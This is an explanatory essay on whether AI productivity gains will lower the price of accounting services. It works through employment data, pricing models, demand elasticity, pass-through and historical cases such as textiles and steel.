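# How AI productivity gains could lower the price of professional services: accounting as the test case

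## What accounting firms sell and how they charge for it

Accountants record what an organisation or a person earns, spends, owns and owes, and report it to owners, lenders, investors and the tax office. Many organisations employ their own accountants, while others pay an outside firm. Accounting firms, like law firms and translation agencies, are professional services businesses, whose main cost is the time of trained people. Generative AI, software that writes text and code and reads documents, could cut the time that much of this work takes, and so the cost of producing it. Whether clients then pay less, whether they buy more accounting as a result, and whether the profession grows or shrinks are separate questions, and the answers probably differ from one kind of accounting work to another.

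### The four products

Bookkeeping is the routine recording of a business's transactions. A bookkeeper enters each sale, bill and payment, assigns it to an account, and checks the books against the bank statement. At the end of the month, the bookkeeper closes the books and produces a balance sheet and an income statement. Firms often provide payroll and invoicing as well. Their bookkeeping customers are mostly small businesses, since larger companies tend to hire their own clerks.

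Both businesses and individuals buy tax preparation. The preparer uses a business's financial records, or a household's wage slips and bank statements, to compute the tax owed, then files the return on time.

In an audit, a client pays an outside firm, the external auditor, to examine its financial statements and report whether they are free of material misstatement, meaning an error big enough to change a reader's decision. The report mainly serves investors and regulators.

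Most of the remaining work is advisory. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Accountants and Auditors*, an entry in the US government's handbook of occupations, gives examples including planning for cash flow, insurance, retirement and the transfer of wealth, and advising companies on the tax advantages of a business decision. Companies and well-off individuals buy advice when they think it will save or earn them more than it costs.

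Much accounting work exists only because a law, regulator or lender requires it. Economists would call this compulsory demand. Tax law requires a return. Publicly traded companies must have a certified public accountant (CPA), an accountant with a state licence, sign the annual and quarterly reports they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US market regulator. A private company may face no such rule but still need audited statements because its bank requires them for a loan. Advisory work is nearly all discretionary, meaning that clients can skip it in a bad year.

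Accountants call tax and audit work "compliance". O'Bannon (2026), in *The Advisory Skills Gap in Accounting*, describes it as firms' traditional main source of revenue. Automation, offshore competitors and commoditisation (clients seeing little difference between one firm's return and another's) have squeezed its margins for years, according to O'Bannon, so the pressure on price predates generative AI.

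The law largely fixes the number of tax returns and public-company audits, but it guarantees outside firms a sale only for the audits. Taxpayers can prepare the returns they are required to file, and business owners can keep the records required to support theirs. A listed company, however, cannot audit itself.

### Clerks and accountants

Two occupations with similar official titles do most of the work at accounting firms. Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks post transactions, reconcile accounts and flag discrepancies. Accountants and auditors interpret those records, prepare tax returns, examine financial statements and explain the results to managers and clients. Employers usually want a bachelor's degree for an accountant and some college for a clerk, and they pay accountants more.

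In 2024 the United States had almost equal numbers of accountants and bookkeeping clerks. The accountants' figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The clerks' job figures come from *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, a reprint of the Bureau's data on the careers site Trade Colleges.

| | Accountants and auditors | Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks |
|---|---|---|
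| Jobs, 2024 | 1,579,800 | 1,613,400 |
| Projected jobs, 2034 | 1,652,600 | 1,519,100 |
| Projected change | +72,800 (+4.6%) | −94,300 (−5.8%) |
| Median pay, May 2024 | $81,680 | $49,210 |
| Median pay, May 2025 | $83,680 | $50,670 |

Accountants' pay varies widely around that median. In 2025, the lowest-paid tenth earned $56,020 or less and the highest-paid tenth earned $144,090 or more, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Wages*, a government-sponsored database.

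In August 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* reported 1,532,400 jobs in 2025 and projected a loss of another 85,600 by 2035. The 2025 figure is 81,000 below the 2024 one, a one-year drop equal to most of the loss the earlier projection had spread over ten years. The two figures come from separate rounds of estimates, so some of the drop may be revision rather than lost jobs, but the occupation is clearly shrinking.

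Most of these people do not work for accounting firms. Firms that sell accounting, tax preparation, bookkeeping and payroll services employed 23 per cent of accountants in 2024; the rest worked for government, banks, manufacturers and other employers, or for themselves. Clerks are spread even more widely, with construction, retail and wholesale trade among their largest employers. When AI speeds up an accountant on a manufacturer's payroll, the manufacturer gets a cheaper or smaller finance department, and no accounting fee changes. Because so much of this work is done in-house, an outside firm offering cheaper bookkeeping can also grow by winning work from clients' own clerks, even if the economy uses no more bookkeeping in total.

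Accounting firms were still adding staff at the start of 2026. CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* (2026), from a trade publisher that tracks official payroll data, put the tax and accounting industry at a record 1,163,600 jobs, up 1.23 per cent in a year. CPA offices had 544,300 of those jobs and had added only 1,700, so nearly all the growth came from elsewhere in the industry. Many jobs in accounting firms are not accounting jobs. CPA Trendlines' *CPAs Not Wanted* puts the number of accountants and auditors across the industry at 330,500, less than a third of its workforce.

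The Bureau expects better software to reach both clerks and accountants, but it projects that employment will fall for clerks and grow for accountants. It reasons that software lets fewer clerks do the same amount of work. It expects automation to make accountants more efficient too, but does not expect overall demand for them to fall, because a growing economy, international trade and complicated tax rules will keep generating work, and because accountants will shift towards analysis and advice. The two forecasts differ mainly in what the Bureau assumes about demand. Those assumptions are judgements, reasonable given the past, rather than measurements of what AI is doing.

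The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment on the assumption that technology will advance at its historical pace. Its account of the 2024–34 round, the source of the accountants' figure, acknowledges that its methods are "not designed to account for rapid change". *Employment Projections* (2026), the release for 2025–35, explains that AI would not change the projected number of jobs if it raised productivity equally in every industry, because the Bureau assumes full employment in the final year and the extra productivity would only raise output. Unequal gains could shift jobs between industries, but the Bureau has no data from which to estimate them and does not try to. It does make some adjustments by hand where the evidence is convincing. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* says these are mostly in a few areas, including the broad groups that contain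 accountants and clerks. The Bureau's charts for the new round show the accountants' group (business and financial occupations) growing by 5.5 per cent and the clerks' group (office and administrative support) shrinking by 4.0 per cent. The previous round projected growth of 5.2 per cent and a decline of 3.9 per cent, so the official outlook barely changed after a year of fast AI progress.

### Three ways to charge

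A firm that bills by the hour multiplies the hours worked by a rate. A 2025 survey by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, the profession's main US body, covered more than 1,000 firms, most of them small, and found a median net rate of $170 an hour, up nearly 7 per cent in two years. A fixed fee is a price the firm and the client agree in advance for a defined piece of work, such as $500 a month for bookkeeping or $900 for a business tax return. A value-based fee is based on what the result is worth to the client. For a tax plan that saves a company $100,000, a firm might charge $20,000, however long the plan took to write.

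How a firm charges determines who gains first when its work speeds up. Bloomberg Government's *AI Efficiency Gains Push Accounting Firms to Reimagine Pricing* (2026) gives an example from Sergio de la Fe, a partner at RSM US, a large firm that serves mid-sized companies. One report for tax clients typically takes 20 hours, but it might take 10 with generative AI and people checking the output. De la Fe asked whether the saving is "all margin for me" or "all price reduction for our client".

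At the survey's $170 hourly rate, that report would cost the client $3,400 for 20 hours of work (an illustration only, since RSM's own rates are surely higher). If the work takes 10 hours and the rate doesn't change, the bill drops to $1,700 and the client keeps the whole saving. The firm loses $1,700 in billing but saves at most about $400 in pay, plus some benefits, because an accountant on the median wage earns about $40 an hour. If the accountant is on a salary, the firm saves nothing until it finds other work to fill the time. Michelle River, who advises firms on pricing, told Bloomberg Government that firms in this position would have to keep adding clients to replace the lost revenue, and that they could not sustain it.

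With a fixed fee of $3,400, the client's bill stays the same. The firm effectively earns $340 an hour, twice as much as before, and has ten hours to sell to someone else. A value-based fee also stays the same at first, because the report is worth as much to the client as before. But what a client will pay depends partly on what the same report would cost elsewhere, and once a rival offers it for $1,700, few clients will still value it at $3,400. Both kinds of fee protect the firm until the next renewal, and how long the protection lasts after that depends on competition.

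This helps explain why so many firm leaders have turned against the billable hour. They also want to recover what they spend on AI tools. RSM US has announced $1 billion of AI investment over three years, and KPMG's Rob Fisher points out that firms often cannot assign such spending to individual projects, so it is hard to recover through an hourly invoice. Staff complain that hourly billing doesn't reward them for finishing early. The argument that clients would benefit from the change is weaker. Jonathan Clark, a partner at the firm RKL, notes that hourly clients often do not know at the outset what a project will cost, but a fixed fee solves that problem as well as a value-based fee does. Most of the people recommending value-based fees either run firms that would keep more of the savings or sell advice to such firms. They may still be right, but clients have reason to consider those interests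 when weighing the recommendation.

### Four terms and a question

The price of an accounting service is what the client pays for a finished piece of work of a given quality, rather than the hourly rate. For example, a client might pay $3,400 for a report. A firm can raise its hourly rate by 7 per cent and still charge much less for the report if the work takes half as many hours, so surveys of billing rates can miss a fall in price.

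The real price is the price adjusted for general inflation. If a tax return costs $400 one year and $412 the next, and prices in general have risen by 3 per cent, its real price has not changed. Pay should be adjusted the same way. CPA Trendlines puts annual raises for accountants and auditors in the industry at under 3 per cent, and calculates that their pay has been falling after inflation.

Productivity, or output per worker, is the amount of work one person completes in a given time. If a preparer who used to finish 200 returns in a tax season now finishes 240 without making more errors, their productivity has risen by 20 per cent.

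Price elasticity of demand is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one per cent. If every preparer in a town cuts the fee by 10 per cent and the town buys 5 per cent more returns, the elasticity is 0.5 and demand is inelastic. If it buys 20 per cent more, the elasticity is 2 and demand is elastic. The dividing line is 1, where the extra sales roughly make up for the lower price.

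When AI lets each accountant produce more and competition lowers prices, the effect on total fees and jobs depends on how much more work clients buy. Suppose a town has 20 tax preparers who each finish 200 returns a season at $400, for a total of 4,000 returns and $1.6 million in fees. AI raises output to 240 returns each, and competition lowers the fee by 10%, to $360. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, clients buy 5% more returns, or 4,200. Total fees fall to about $1.51 million, and the work needs only 17 or 18 preparers. At an elasticity of 1.5, clients buy 4,600 returns and total fees rise to about $1.66 million, but the work needs only about 19 preparers. At an elasticity of 2, they buy 4,800 returns, total fees rise to about $1.73 million, and all 20 preparers keep their jobs.

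## How higher output per worker turns into a lower price

In the town with 20 tax preparers, the number who kept their jobs depended on how many more returns people bought at an assumed lower fee. In practice, a fee can fall by a larger or smaller percentage than the time the work takes, depending on what happens to accountants' pay, how hard firms compete and how much of the job AI speeds up.

*AI and Jobs* (Bessen 2018) uses a short model to explain employment in cotton mills, and the same algebra works just as well for tax returns.

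### With pay held fixed

Let A be the number of jobs one accountant finishes in an hour, and let w be the pay for that hour. Suppose firms compete freely and have no costs except labour. A firm that charged more than the labour in a job costs would lose the client to a cheaper rival, so the price settles at

P = w / A

At that price clients buy some number of jobs, D(P). Dividing by the number of jobs finished per hour gives the hours of work they need:

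L = D(P) / A

If output per hour rises by 1%, the price falls by about 1% and clients buy e% more jobs, where e is the price elasticity of demand. Each job also takes about 1% less time. Total hours therefore change by roughly (e − 1)%, so they rise when e is above 1 and fall when it is below 1.

Suppose a job takes ten hours at $100 an hour and sells for $1,000. Clients buy 100 of these jobs a year, which comes to 1,000 hours and $100,000 in fees. AI then doubles output per hour, so the job takes five hours and competition brings the price down to $500. If the price elasticity of demand is e in absolute value, each 1% fall in price raises the number of jobs by about e%. These increases compound, so halving the price multiplies the number of jobs by 2^e.

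If e is 0.3, clients buy 123 jobs. Those jobs need 616 hours and bring in $61,600, so hours and fees both fall by 38%. If e is 1, clients buy 200 jobs, and hours and fees are unchanged. If e is 2, they buy 400, and hours and fees both double. Economists call this last case the Jevons effect, after William Stanley Jevons, who argued in 1865 that greater efficiency would lead people to use more coal. Hours and fees move together in all three cases because fees are hours times a fixed rate of pay.

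The published evidence suggests that doubling is a generous assumption. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a review that found AI usually raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled studies and by 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. With a 30% gain, the $1,000 job would cost $769, and hours would fall by 17% at an elasticity of 0.3 or rise by 30% at an elasticity of 2. Those studies tested older models than firms can buy now, so bigger gains are plausible.

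The elasticity can change as the price falls. Bessen assumes that buyers have many possible uses for a product, each worth a different amount to them, and that they buy for every use worth more than the price. A cut from a high price makes many more uses worthwhile, but a cut from a low price adds few because buyers already buy for most of them. Bessen proves that for several common distributions of these values, e is above 1 at high prices and below 1 at low ones.

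In one of them, the exponential distribution, e is proportional to the price. If e is 2 at $1,000, it is 1 at $500 and 0.5 at $250. If output per hour then doubled three times, the 1,000 hours of work would rise to about 1,360, then fall to 1,120 and then 720. A profession could therefore grow through the first round of automation and still shrink in the next. *Automation and Jobs* (Bessen, 2017) found this kind of rise and fall in two centuries of US textile, steel and car making.

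### When pay moves too

Pay is unlikely to stay at $100 an hour if clients suddenly need 38% fewer hours. Some accountants will leave for other work, and others will accept lower pay. The elasticity of labour supply, n, is the percentage by which accountants reduce the hours they offer when pay falls by 1%. Pay stays fixed only in the extreme case where n is infinite, meaning that every accountant could earn the same elsewhere and would leave over a small pay cut.

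To solve for pay, express each quantity as a multiple of its starting value and keep e constant. Clients need (w/A)^(−e) / A hours, which simplifies to w^(−e) × A^(e−1). Accountants offer w^n hours. Setting the two equal gives w^(e+n) = A^(e−1), and so

w = A^((e−1)/(e+n))

The price is still w/A, which gives

P = A^(−(1+n)/(e+n))

The table shows what happens when output per hour doubles, first with pay fixed and then with n equal to 1.

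| | e = 0.3 | e = 1 | e = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pay fixed:** price | −50% | −50% | −50% |
| Number of jobs bought | +23% | +100% | +300% |
| Hours and fees | −38% | 0 | +100% |
| **Pay adjusts (n = 1):** price | −66% | −50% | −37% |
| Pay per hour | −31% | 0 | +26% |
| Hours | −31% | 0 | +26% |
| Fees | −53% | 0 | +59% |

With inelastic demand the price falls to $344, below the $500 that the time saving alone would produce. Clients want only a few more jobs, so when each job takes half the hours, accountants offer more hours than clients want. Their pay drops from $100 to $69 an hour, and competition passes that saving on to clients as well. Pay falls whenever e is below 1. When e is 2, clients want more hours than accountants offer at the old rate, so pay rises to $126 an hour and the five-hour job costs $630.

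When accountants' pay falls, their services become cheaper and attract more clients, so hours fall by 31% instead of 38%. But the accountants who remain earn less per hour, so their total income falls by 53%.

The value of n for accountants matters a good deal, and it is probably lower when pay rises than when it falls. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?*, cites an extreme case of easy entry: when house prices rose, so many people became real estate brokers that brokers' average pay did not rise at all. New accountants would take years to qualify. Leaving is easier, because most accountants already work outside accounting firms, and a firm's staff could move to a manufacturer's finance department if pay fell. They would have fewer such jobs to move to if AI is shrinking finance departments too. With n at 4 and e at 0.3, pay falls by only 11%, but hours fall by 36%.

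The model also overstates how far lower pay can reduce a fee, because it treats the whole fee as pay. Only about $40 of the $170 median hourly rate is the accountant's pay. The rest covers benefits, support staff, rent, software and the partners' income. Cutting the accountant's pay by 31% would lower the fee by about 7%. But partners' income is also payment for accounting work and would probably shrink in a price war, so the true effect is between 7% and the model's estimate.

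### The parts of the job AI leaves alone

AI rarely speeds up a whole job evenly. It may read the invoices and draft the return in minutes, but the accountant still has to chase the client for missing papers, settle the doubtful items and sign. Suppose a job takes ten hours at a labor cost of $100 an hour, and AI makes six of those hours ten times faster. Those six hours shrink to 36 minutes, so the job now takes 4.6 hours and costs $460, which is 54% less. At the same hourly cost, the saving can't exceed 60%, because the other four hours would still cost $400 even if AI did its part instantly.

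Once AI has made some tasks much faster, speeding them up further hardly helps. Going from ten times to a hundred times the original speed would save another $54, while having AI do one of the four remaining hours of work at ten times the speed would save $90.

Economists often call these bottleneck tasks weak links. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) applies the idea to the whole economy. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert, so growth would accelerate only after AI had taken over the vast majority of such tasks. In a talk that Balsinde (2026) summarised, Jones and Tonetti said that infinite productivity in the tasks that software does now would raise GDP by only about 2%.

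The ceiling on output depends on how easily technology can stand in for people. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) gives the example of an occupation that produces ten reports from ten units of technology and ten of human effort, with equal weight on each. If the two are poor substitutes (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), making the technology twice as effective raises output to 13.3 reports. If they are good substitutes (an elasticity of 5), output reaches 14.8. The gap widens as the technology improves. Under the paper's formula, output in the first case never exceeds 20 reports, however good the technology becomes, while output in the second case has no limit.

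AI can also save different amounts of time on two jobs with the same number of AI-friendly hours. In the model in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026), gains depend on whether the steps suited to AI are next to each other, so that AI can do several in a row. Suppose an accountant needs half an hour to check the work each time AI hands it back. The job takes 5.1 hours if the six AI-friendly hours are consecutive, and 6.1 if they are split into three stretches. A firm may even give AI a step that people do better, to avoid an extra handoff.

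The time saved need not lower the price. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models workers who spend the time they save on the remaining tasks and do them better. Those tasks become more valuable, and workers' income can rise even as AI does more of the job. An accountant might use five saved hours to review a client's contracts, still charge $1,000 and deliver a better return. The price of work of a given quality would have fallen, even though the client's bill stayed the same.

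Pay can also fall while employment grows. EIG's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, an essay by Gans, describes how this happens when AI takes over the part of a job that required expertise, so that more people can do the rest. In accounting, clerks would prepare returns that firms used to give to accountants.

This analysis assumes that accounting still takes some human hours. If AI did the whole job, L would be zero and the elasticity of demand would no longer matter to accountants. *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (Bessen, 2019) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010 and attributed the disappearance of only one, elevator operator, mainly to automation. Bessen expected AI to keep automating parts of jobs for another ten or twenty years, but that forecast predates generative AI, so it deserves less weight than the algebra. Audits are better protected from full automation because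 a CPA has to sign them.

### What the AI costs

The formula P = w/A leaves out the cost of the AI. Adding $90 of AI cost to the 4.6-hour job raises its price to $550. Hours per job are then down 54% but the price is down only 45%, and clients respond to the price. To keep total hours level, they would have to buy 2.17 times as many jobs. A 45% price cut increases demand that much only if the elasticity e is about 1.3 (the logarithm of 2.17 divided by the logarithm of 1,000/550). Without the AI cost, an elasticity of 1 would be enough.

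At an elasticity between 1 and 1.3, the industry's total fees rise but accountants work fewer hours. At 1.2, for example, fees rise by 13% and hours fall by 6%, because $90 of every $550 in fees now goes to the AI supplier.

For light use, $90 is far too high. Steele and Cruz cite a study of nearly 22,000 firms in which the heaviest-spending third of AI adopters paid an average of $33 per employee per month. If an employee finished 35 of these jobs in a month, that spending would add about a dollar to the cost of each. Having AI work through thousands of documents and check its own results costs much more. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) explains why firms may automate only part of a task. For many tasks, going from partial to full automation is disproportionately expensive, so it is cheaper to have AI do the part it does well and people do the rest.

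Up-front spending, such as RSM US's $1 billion over three years, stays the same whether or not the firm takes on one more client. If competition pushes the price down to the cost of the next job, fees won't cover that spending. A firm can recover it only by getting ahead of its rivals for a while or by having lasting power over its fees.

### How much of the saving reaches the client

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches the client as a lower price. In the model so far it is 100%, because competing firms with a constant cost per job can't charge more than that cost for long. RBB Economics' *Cost pass-through* (2014), a review for the Office of Fair Trading, then the UK's competition regulator, explains what happens in less competitive markets.

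In a hypothetical town with a single accounting firm, nobody hires the firm at $1,800, and every $10 off the fee brings in one more job, so its demand curve is a straight line. When a job costs the firm $1,000 to produce, its most profitable fee is $1,400, which brings in 40 jobs and a profit of $16,000. Suppose AI cuts the cost to $500. If the firm kept its fee at $1,400, it would make $36,000. If it passed on the entire $500 saving and charged $900, it would sell 90 jobs and also make $36,000. Its most profitable fee is now $1,150, at which it sells 65 jobs and makes $42,250, so it passes on exactly half of the saving.

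A monopolist facing straight-line demand passes on half of a cost saving. If buyers instead become less sensitive as the price rises, it passes on more than half, and in some cases more than the whole saving. The share also depends on the number of firms. *Does competition increase pass-through?* (Ritz, 2019) shows that, with straight-line demand and equal firms that choose how much work to take on, the share rises from 50% for one firm towards 100% for many. The same formula gives 80% for four firms.

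Surprisingly, work in the town would fall by the same percentage with or without competition. The monopolist's hours fall from 400 to 325, or 19%. If competing firms served the same clients, the price would fall from $1,000 to $500 and jobs would rise from 80 to 130, but hours would fall from 800 to 650, also 19%. The monopoly does affect how much work there is to begin with and who keeps the money.

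Ritz's main point is that more competition can mean less pass-through if each extra job costs more to produce than the last. This happens to some extent in accounting during tax season. A firm whose partners can't review any more returns before the deadline has little reason to cut its fee when preparation gets cheaper, because it couldn't serve the clients a lower fee would attract. If firms can't expand at all, pass-through is zero.

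The general formula for pass-through in a competitive market is 1/(1 + e/s), where s is the elasticity of supply. *Pass-through as an Economic Tool* (Weyl and Fabinger, 2012) traces it back to the nineteenth century. Pass-through under this formula never exceeds 100%, but that limit doesn't contradict the 66% price fall in the table, because the formula is for a cost like a tax on each job. Cutting such a tax doesn't change the hours in a job, so when clients buy more, accountants become scarcer and their pay rises, which offsets part of the cut. AI reduces the hours in each job, which can leave accountants less scarce than before.

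How much of a saving reaches clients also depends on whether one firm or the whole industry has it. If only one small firm in a competitive market can do the job for $500, the going price stays at $1,000 and the firm keeps the difference until its rivals catch up. RBB Economics finds that firms typically pass on less of a saving that only they have than of one the whole industry shares, though the size of the gap varies from model to model and the evidence on it is thin. Early adopters of AI may therefore report high margins that are a poor guide to the fees clients will pay in five years.

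Prices also take time to move. *Appendix 7.2*, a UK official paper on pass-through, distinguishes the degree of pass-through from its speed and notes that prices sometimes rise quickly when costs go up but fall slowly when costs go down. RBB Economics found that such differences don't last in the long run. The delay still matters to staff, because while a client is on a fixed fee of $1,000, a job that used to take ten hours takes five, and the client buys no more jobs. Hours therefore fall by half, whatever the elasticity of demand. Any increase in demand comes after the fee falls.

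### Undercutting in a market that hardly grows

A monopolist would not keep its fee at a level where e is 0.3. Raising the fee by 1% would lose it only 0.3% of its jobs, so it would keep raising the fee until clients became more sensitive to price. If demand for tax returns is that inelastic and fees stay moderate, competition from other firms is most likely holding them down.

Firm elasticity is higher than market elasticity because a firm's clients can switch to its rivals. Suppose that of every 100 clients a firm loses by raising its fee, 95 go to a rival and five stop buying the service. If the firm's own elasticity is 6, it loses 6% of its work when it alone raises its fee by 1%. If every firm raises its fee by 1%, clients have no cheaper rival to go to, so only the five in every 100 who would stop buying leave. The market elasticity is therefore 5% of 6, or 0.3.

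If ten such firms share the 100 jobs at $1,000 each after AI has cut the cost per job to $500, each firm makes a profit of $5,000. One firm drops its fee to $950, wins three or four jobs from the others and makes about $6,100. The others then match its fee. At $950 the whole market buys only one or two more jobs, so each firm is back to about ten jobs and makes about $4,600, less than before the first cut. But each firm now has as much reason to cut to $900 as the first firm had to cut to $950. The price keeps falling until it reaches about $600, where a further cut would no longer raise a firm's profit. It would end up closer to $500 if clients switched firms more readily.

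Each fee cut made sense for the firm that made it, and together the cuts lowered the industry's fees by about 30%. A partner who has won clients by charging less may believe that demand is elastic, and for that one firm it is. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a similar race to automate. Each firm expects to gain market share by automating more than its rivals, but the gains cancel out when all of them do it. Output rises, the price falls in proportion and the sector's revenue stays the same.

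### Clients who do the work themselves

So far clients have had two choices, paying a firm or going without. AI also makes it cheaper for them to do their own books and returns. Bessen's model excludes this possibility because, according to a footnote, it works only if the product has no close substitutes or if the price of those substitutes changes relatively little. In accounting, AI is lowering both the price of a firm's services and the cost of doing the work oneself.

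Self-service software reduces the number of jobs firms sell at any given fee. Suppose it takes 30% of demand at every price. If output per hour doubles, pay stays fixed and the elasticity of demand is 2, clients buy 280 jobs from firms for every 100 they bought before, instead of 400, and hours rise by 40% instead of doubling. If the elasticity is 0.3, they buy 86 jobs and hours fall by 57%. Hours stay level if the elasticity is about 1.5.

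This makes the elasticity hard to measure from a before-and-after comparison. If the true elasticity is 1, the fee halves and 30% of demand goes to software, firms sell 140 jobs instead of 100. Someone comparing only fees and jobs sold would estimate an elasticity of about 0.5 and conclude that buyers don't much care about price, even though many have switched to software that does the same work for less.

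### What sellers lose and buyers gain

Most of a fall in total fees is money that clients no longer have to spend, though it is often described as a loss. In the earlier example of 100 jobs, with e at 0.3 and n at 1, the price falls to $344 and accounting fees drop from $100,000 to $47,400. The buyers of the original 100 jobs save $65,600. They and others also buy 38 more jobs, each worth more to them than its new price, which brings the total gain to about $75,100.

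Accountants lose less than the $52,600 fall in fees, because those who leave the work can use their time for something else. Their loss is about $26,300, measured as the drop in what they earn above the least they would have accepted for each hour. Buyers could compensate them in full and still come out nearly $49,000 ahead. But the market doesn't require buyers to do this, and the loss is spread over far fewer people than the gain.

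When e is 2, buyers gain about $58,700 and accountants gain about $29,400. Inelastic demand gives buyers the larger gain because they get almost the same work done for much less money.

### Baumol's cost disease

The prices of many other services have risen for decades. William Baumol explained why in the 1960s, and economists call the effect the cost disease. A barber gives about as many haircuts a day as a barber did in 1960. Factory workers produce far more than they did then and earn more for it, so barbers' pay has to rise too to keep people in the job. In P = w/A, w rises with pay in the rest of the economy while A stays about the same, so P rises. Autor lists restaurant meals, cleaning and personal fitness alongside haircuts among the services where technology has changed little. As incomes grew, people bought more of these services despite their higher relative prices, so employment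 in them could grow.

The cost disease raises the real price of accounting when real pay across the economy grows faster than accountants' output per hour. If real pay grows by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, and an accounting job that still takes ten hours goes from $1,000 to $2,000 in real terms. With AI, output per hour would have to grow by 2% a year to keep the real price constant, and by more than that to lower it.

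Bottleneck tasks, which only a person can do, bring back Baumol's cost disease. After AI has cut the job to 4.6 hours, four of those hours are bottleneck tasks, and they get more expensive every year as pay rises. If real pay grows 2% a year, the real price would fall from $1,000 to $460 and then climb to $920 over the next 35 years, unless AI kept taking over more of the work.

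## How much more accounting buyers want when it is cheaper

If AI halves the hours in an accounting job and the fee halves too, accountants keep all their hours only if clients buy at least twice as many jobs. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, expects clients to buy more than that, according to an April article, *A 160-year-old paradox explains why AI will create more lawyers and accountants* (Angelo, 2026). The Jevons effect, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use, has continued to come up in arguments about white-collar jobs. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, cited it in May while backing away from his own predictions of mass job losses (Fortune, 2026).

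### The case for a much bigger market

In a note published in May, Slok argues that Excel 5.0, which Microsoft released in 1993 with a built-in language for automating repetitive work, made financial analysis, reporting and record-keeping so much cheaper that far more businesses could use them, and the number of accountants rose (Apollo, 2026). *AI Will Create More Jobs, Not Fewer* (Slok, 2026) gives medical scans as another example. The cost of PET, CT and MRI scans has fallen by 70%, doctors order many more of them, and radiologists have become more numerous and better paid. Slok expects the same from AI in finance, consulting and law.

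Excel is a better comparison than scans for AI in accounting, because it saved accountants' own time. The price of a scan covers the machine, its operator and the time a radiologist spends reading the images. If most of the saving came from the machine, each scan still takes about as much of the radiologist's time as before, so any increase in scans creates work for radiologists. Their hours would rise even if demand had an elasticity of only 0.3. AI cuts the accountant's time per job, so demand has to respond much more strongly to lower prices for accountants' total hours to rise.

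*The Jevons Paradox and Insatiable Humans* (Maksymov, 2026) uses a longer record to argue that buyers want more accounting when it gets cheaper. The number of US accountants quadrupled between 1980 and 2022, growing nearly seven times as fast as the population, after spreadsheets had automated the core of their work. The size of the economy is a better comparison than population because businesses need most of the accounting, and the US economy roughly tripled over those years. Relative to the economy, the number of accountants rose by about a third. That increase could reflect a Jevons effect, new regulation, or employers giving the title of accountant to people they would once have hired as clerks.

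By making accounting cheaper, AI can increase demand for it only if some buyers want more than they can afford now. Small businesses are the obvious candidates. A restaurant owner might turn down a monthly cash forecast at $1,500 but take it at $300. *What a 160-Year-Old Paradox Reveals About AI and Accounting Jobs* (2026), a review of Slok's argument by the training company MYCPE ONE, lists forecasting and scenario planning as work that cheaper accounting could bring to such clients. MYCPE ONE doubts that junior staff would get much of this work, citing research in which employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed jobs has fallen by 13% since 2022. That figure covers all exposed occupations, not only accounting.

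### One return a year

The pessimistic argument starts with the accounting that the law requires. If fees halve, some people who had been doing their own returns may hire an accountant, but a household will still file one return a year and a listed company will still buy one audit.

One occupation can have a nearly fixed amount of work even while the economy as a whole has plenty for everyone to do. Optimists sometimes call this idea the lump of labour fallacy, but that fallacy is the mistaken belief that the whole economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Fortune reported that the publisher Wolters Kluwer had made a version of the optimists' point about lawyers, saying that AI was freeing them for strategy and counselling and that legal teams were not getting smaller.

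The time clients must spend on discretionary work also limits how much of it they buy. Say a monthly cash-flow review costs $300 and takes the owner four hours to prepare for and discuss. If the owner's time is worth $75 an hour, the full cost is $600. Halving the fee cuts that total by only a quarter, so it brings in much less new work than a 50% discount suggests. AI could shorten the owner's four hours as well, but someone still has to read the forecast and decide what to do about it.

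Accounting firms sell both compulsory and discretionary work, so the effect on the profession depends on the mix and on where AI saves time. Suppose compliance takes 70 of every 100 hours and has a price elasticity of 0.2, while advice takes the other 30 and has an elasticity of 2. Suppose also that hourly pay stays fixed and fees fall in proportion to the hours per job. These numbers are invented, but the pattern holds for any similar mix.

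| Hours of work | Before AI | Output per hour up 20% on everything | Output per hour doubles on everything | Doubles on compliance, up 30% on advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 70 | 60.5 | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Advice | 30 | 36.0 | 60.0 | 39.0 |
| Total | 100 | 96.5 | 100.2 | 79.2 |

A small productivity gain reduces the profession's total hours, because the average elasticity at the start is only 0.74. Doubling productivity does not reduce them, because by then advice has grown from 30% of the work to 60% and the average elasticity has risen to about 1.3. A researcher who extrapolated from clients' response to a small fee cut would therefore wrongly predict that a large cut also reduces hours.

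AI is probably better suited to reading invoices and filling in returns than to helping a client plan a succession. If it saves the most time on compliance, as in the last column, the fees that fall furthest are the ones clients respond to least, and total hours drop by 21%. The table also holds the elasticity of demand for advice constant, whereas in Bessen's exponential example elasticity falls from 2 to 1 as the price halves. With that demand curve, doubling output per hour on all work would raise advisory hours from 30 to only about 41, and total hours would fall to 81.

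### Cloth, steel and cars

Bessen has the best historical evidence that buyers eventually respond less to lower prices. Jobs in US cotton textiles and primary steel grew for a century or more while the mills automated rapidly, and automation brought sharp job losses only later. A change in the speed of automation can't explain the reversal, because output per worker grew at similar rates while employment rose and while it fell.

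Buyers' response to productivity gains weakened over time. Bessen plots consumption per person against output per worker for cloth, steel and cars. Both scales are logarithmic, so the slope of each line is an elasticity, the percentage change in consumption that accompanies a 1% rise in output per worker. All three slopes start above 1 and end below it, so productivity gains of the same size first added jobs and later reduced them.

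He attributes this to satiation. In the early nineteenth century the average American adult owned one set of clothes. Cloth was expensive, and people made much of it slowly at home. When factories brought the price down, people bought second and third sets. By the middle of the twentieth century most Americans had full closets and were using cloth for curtains and upholstery, so further price cuts no longer led them to buy much more.

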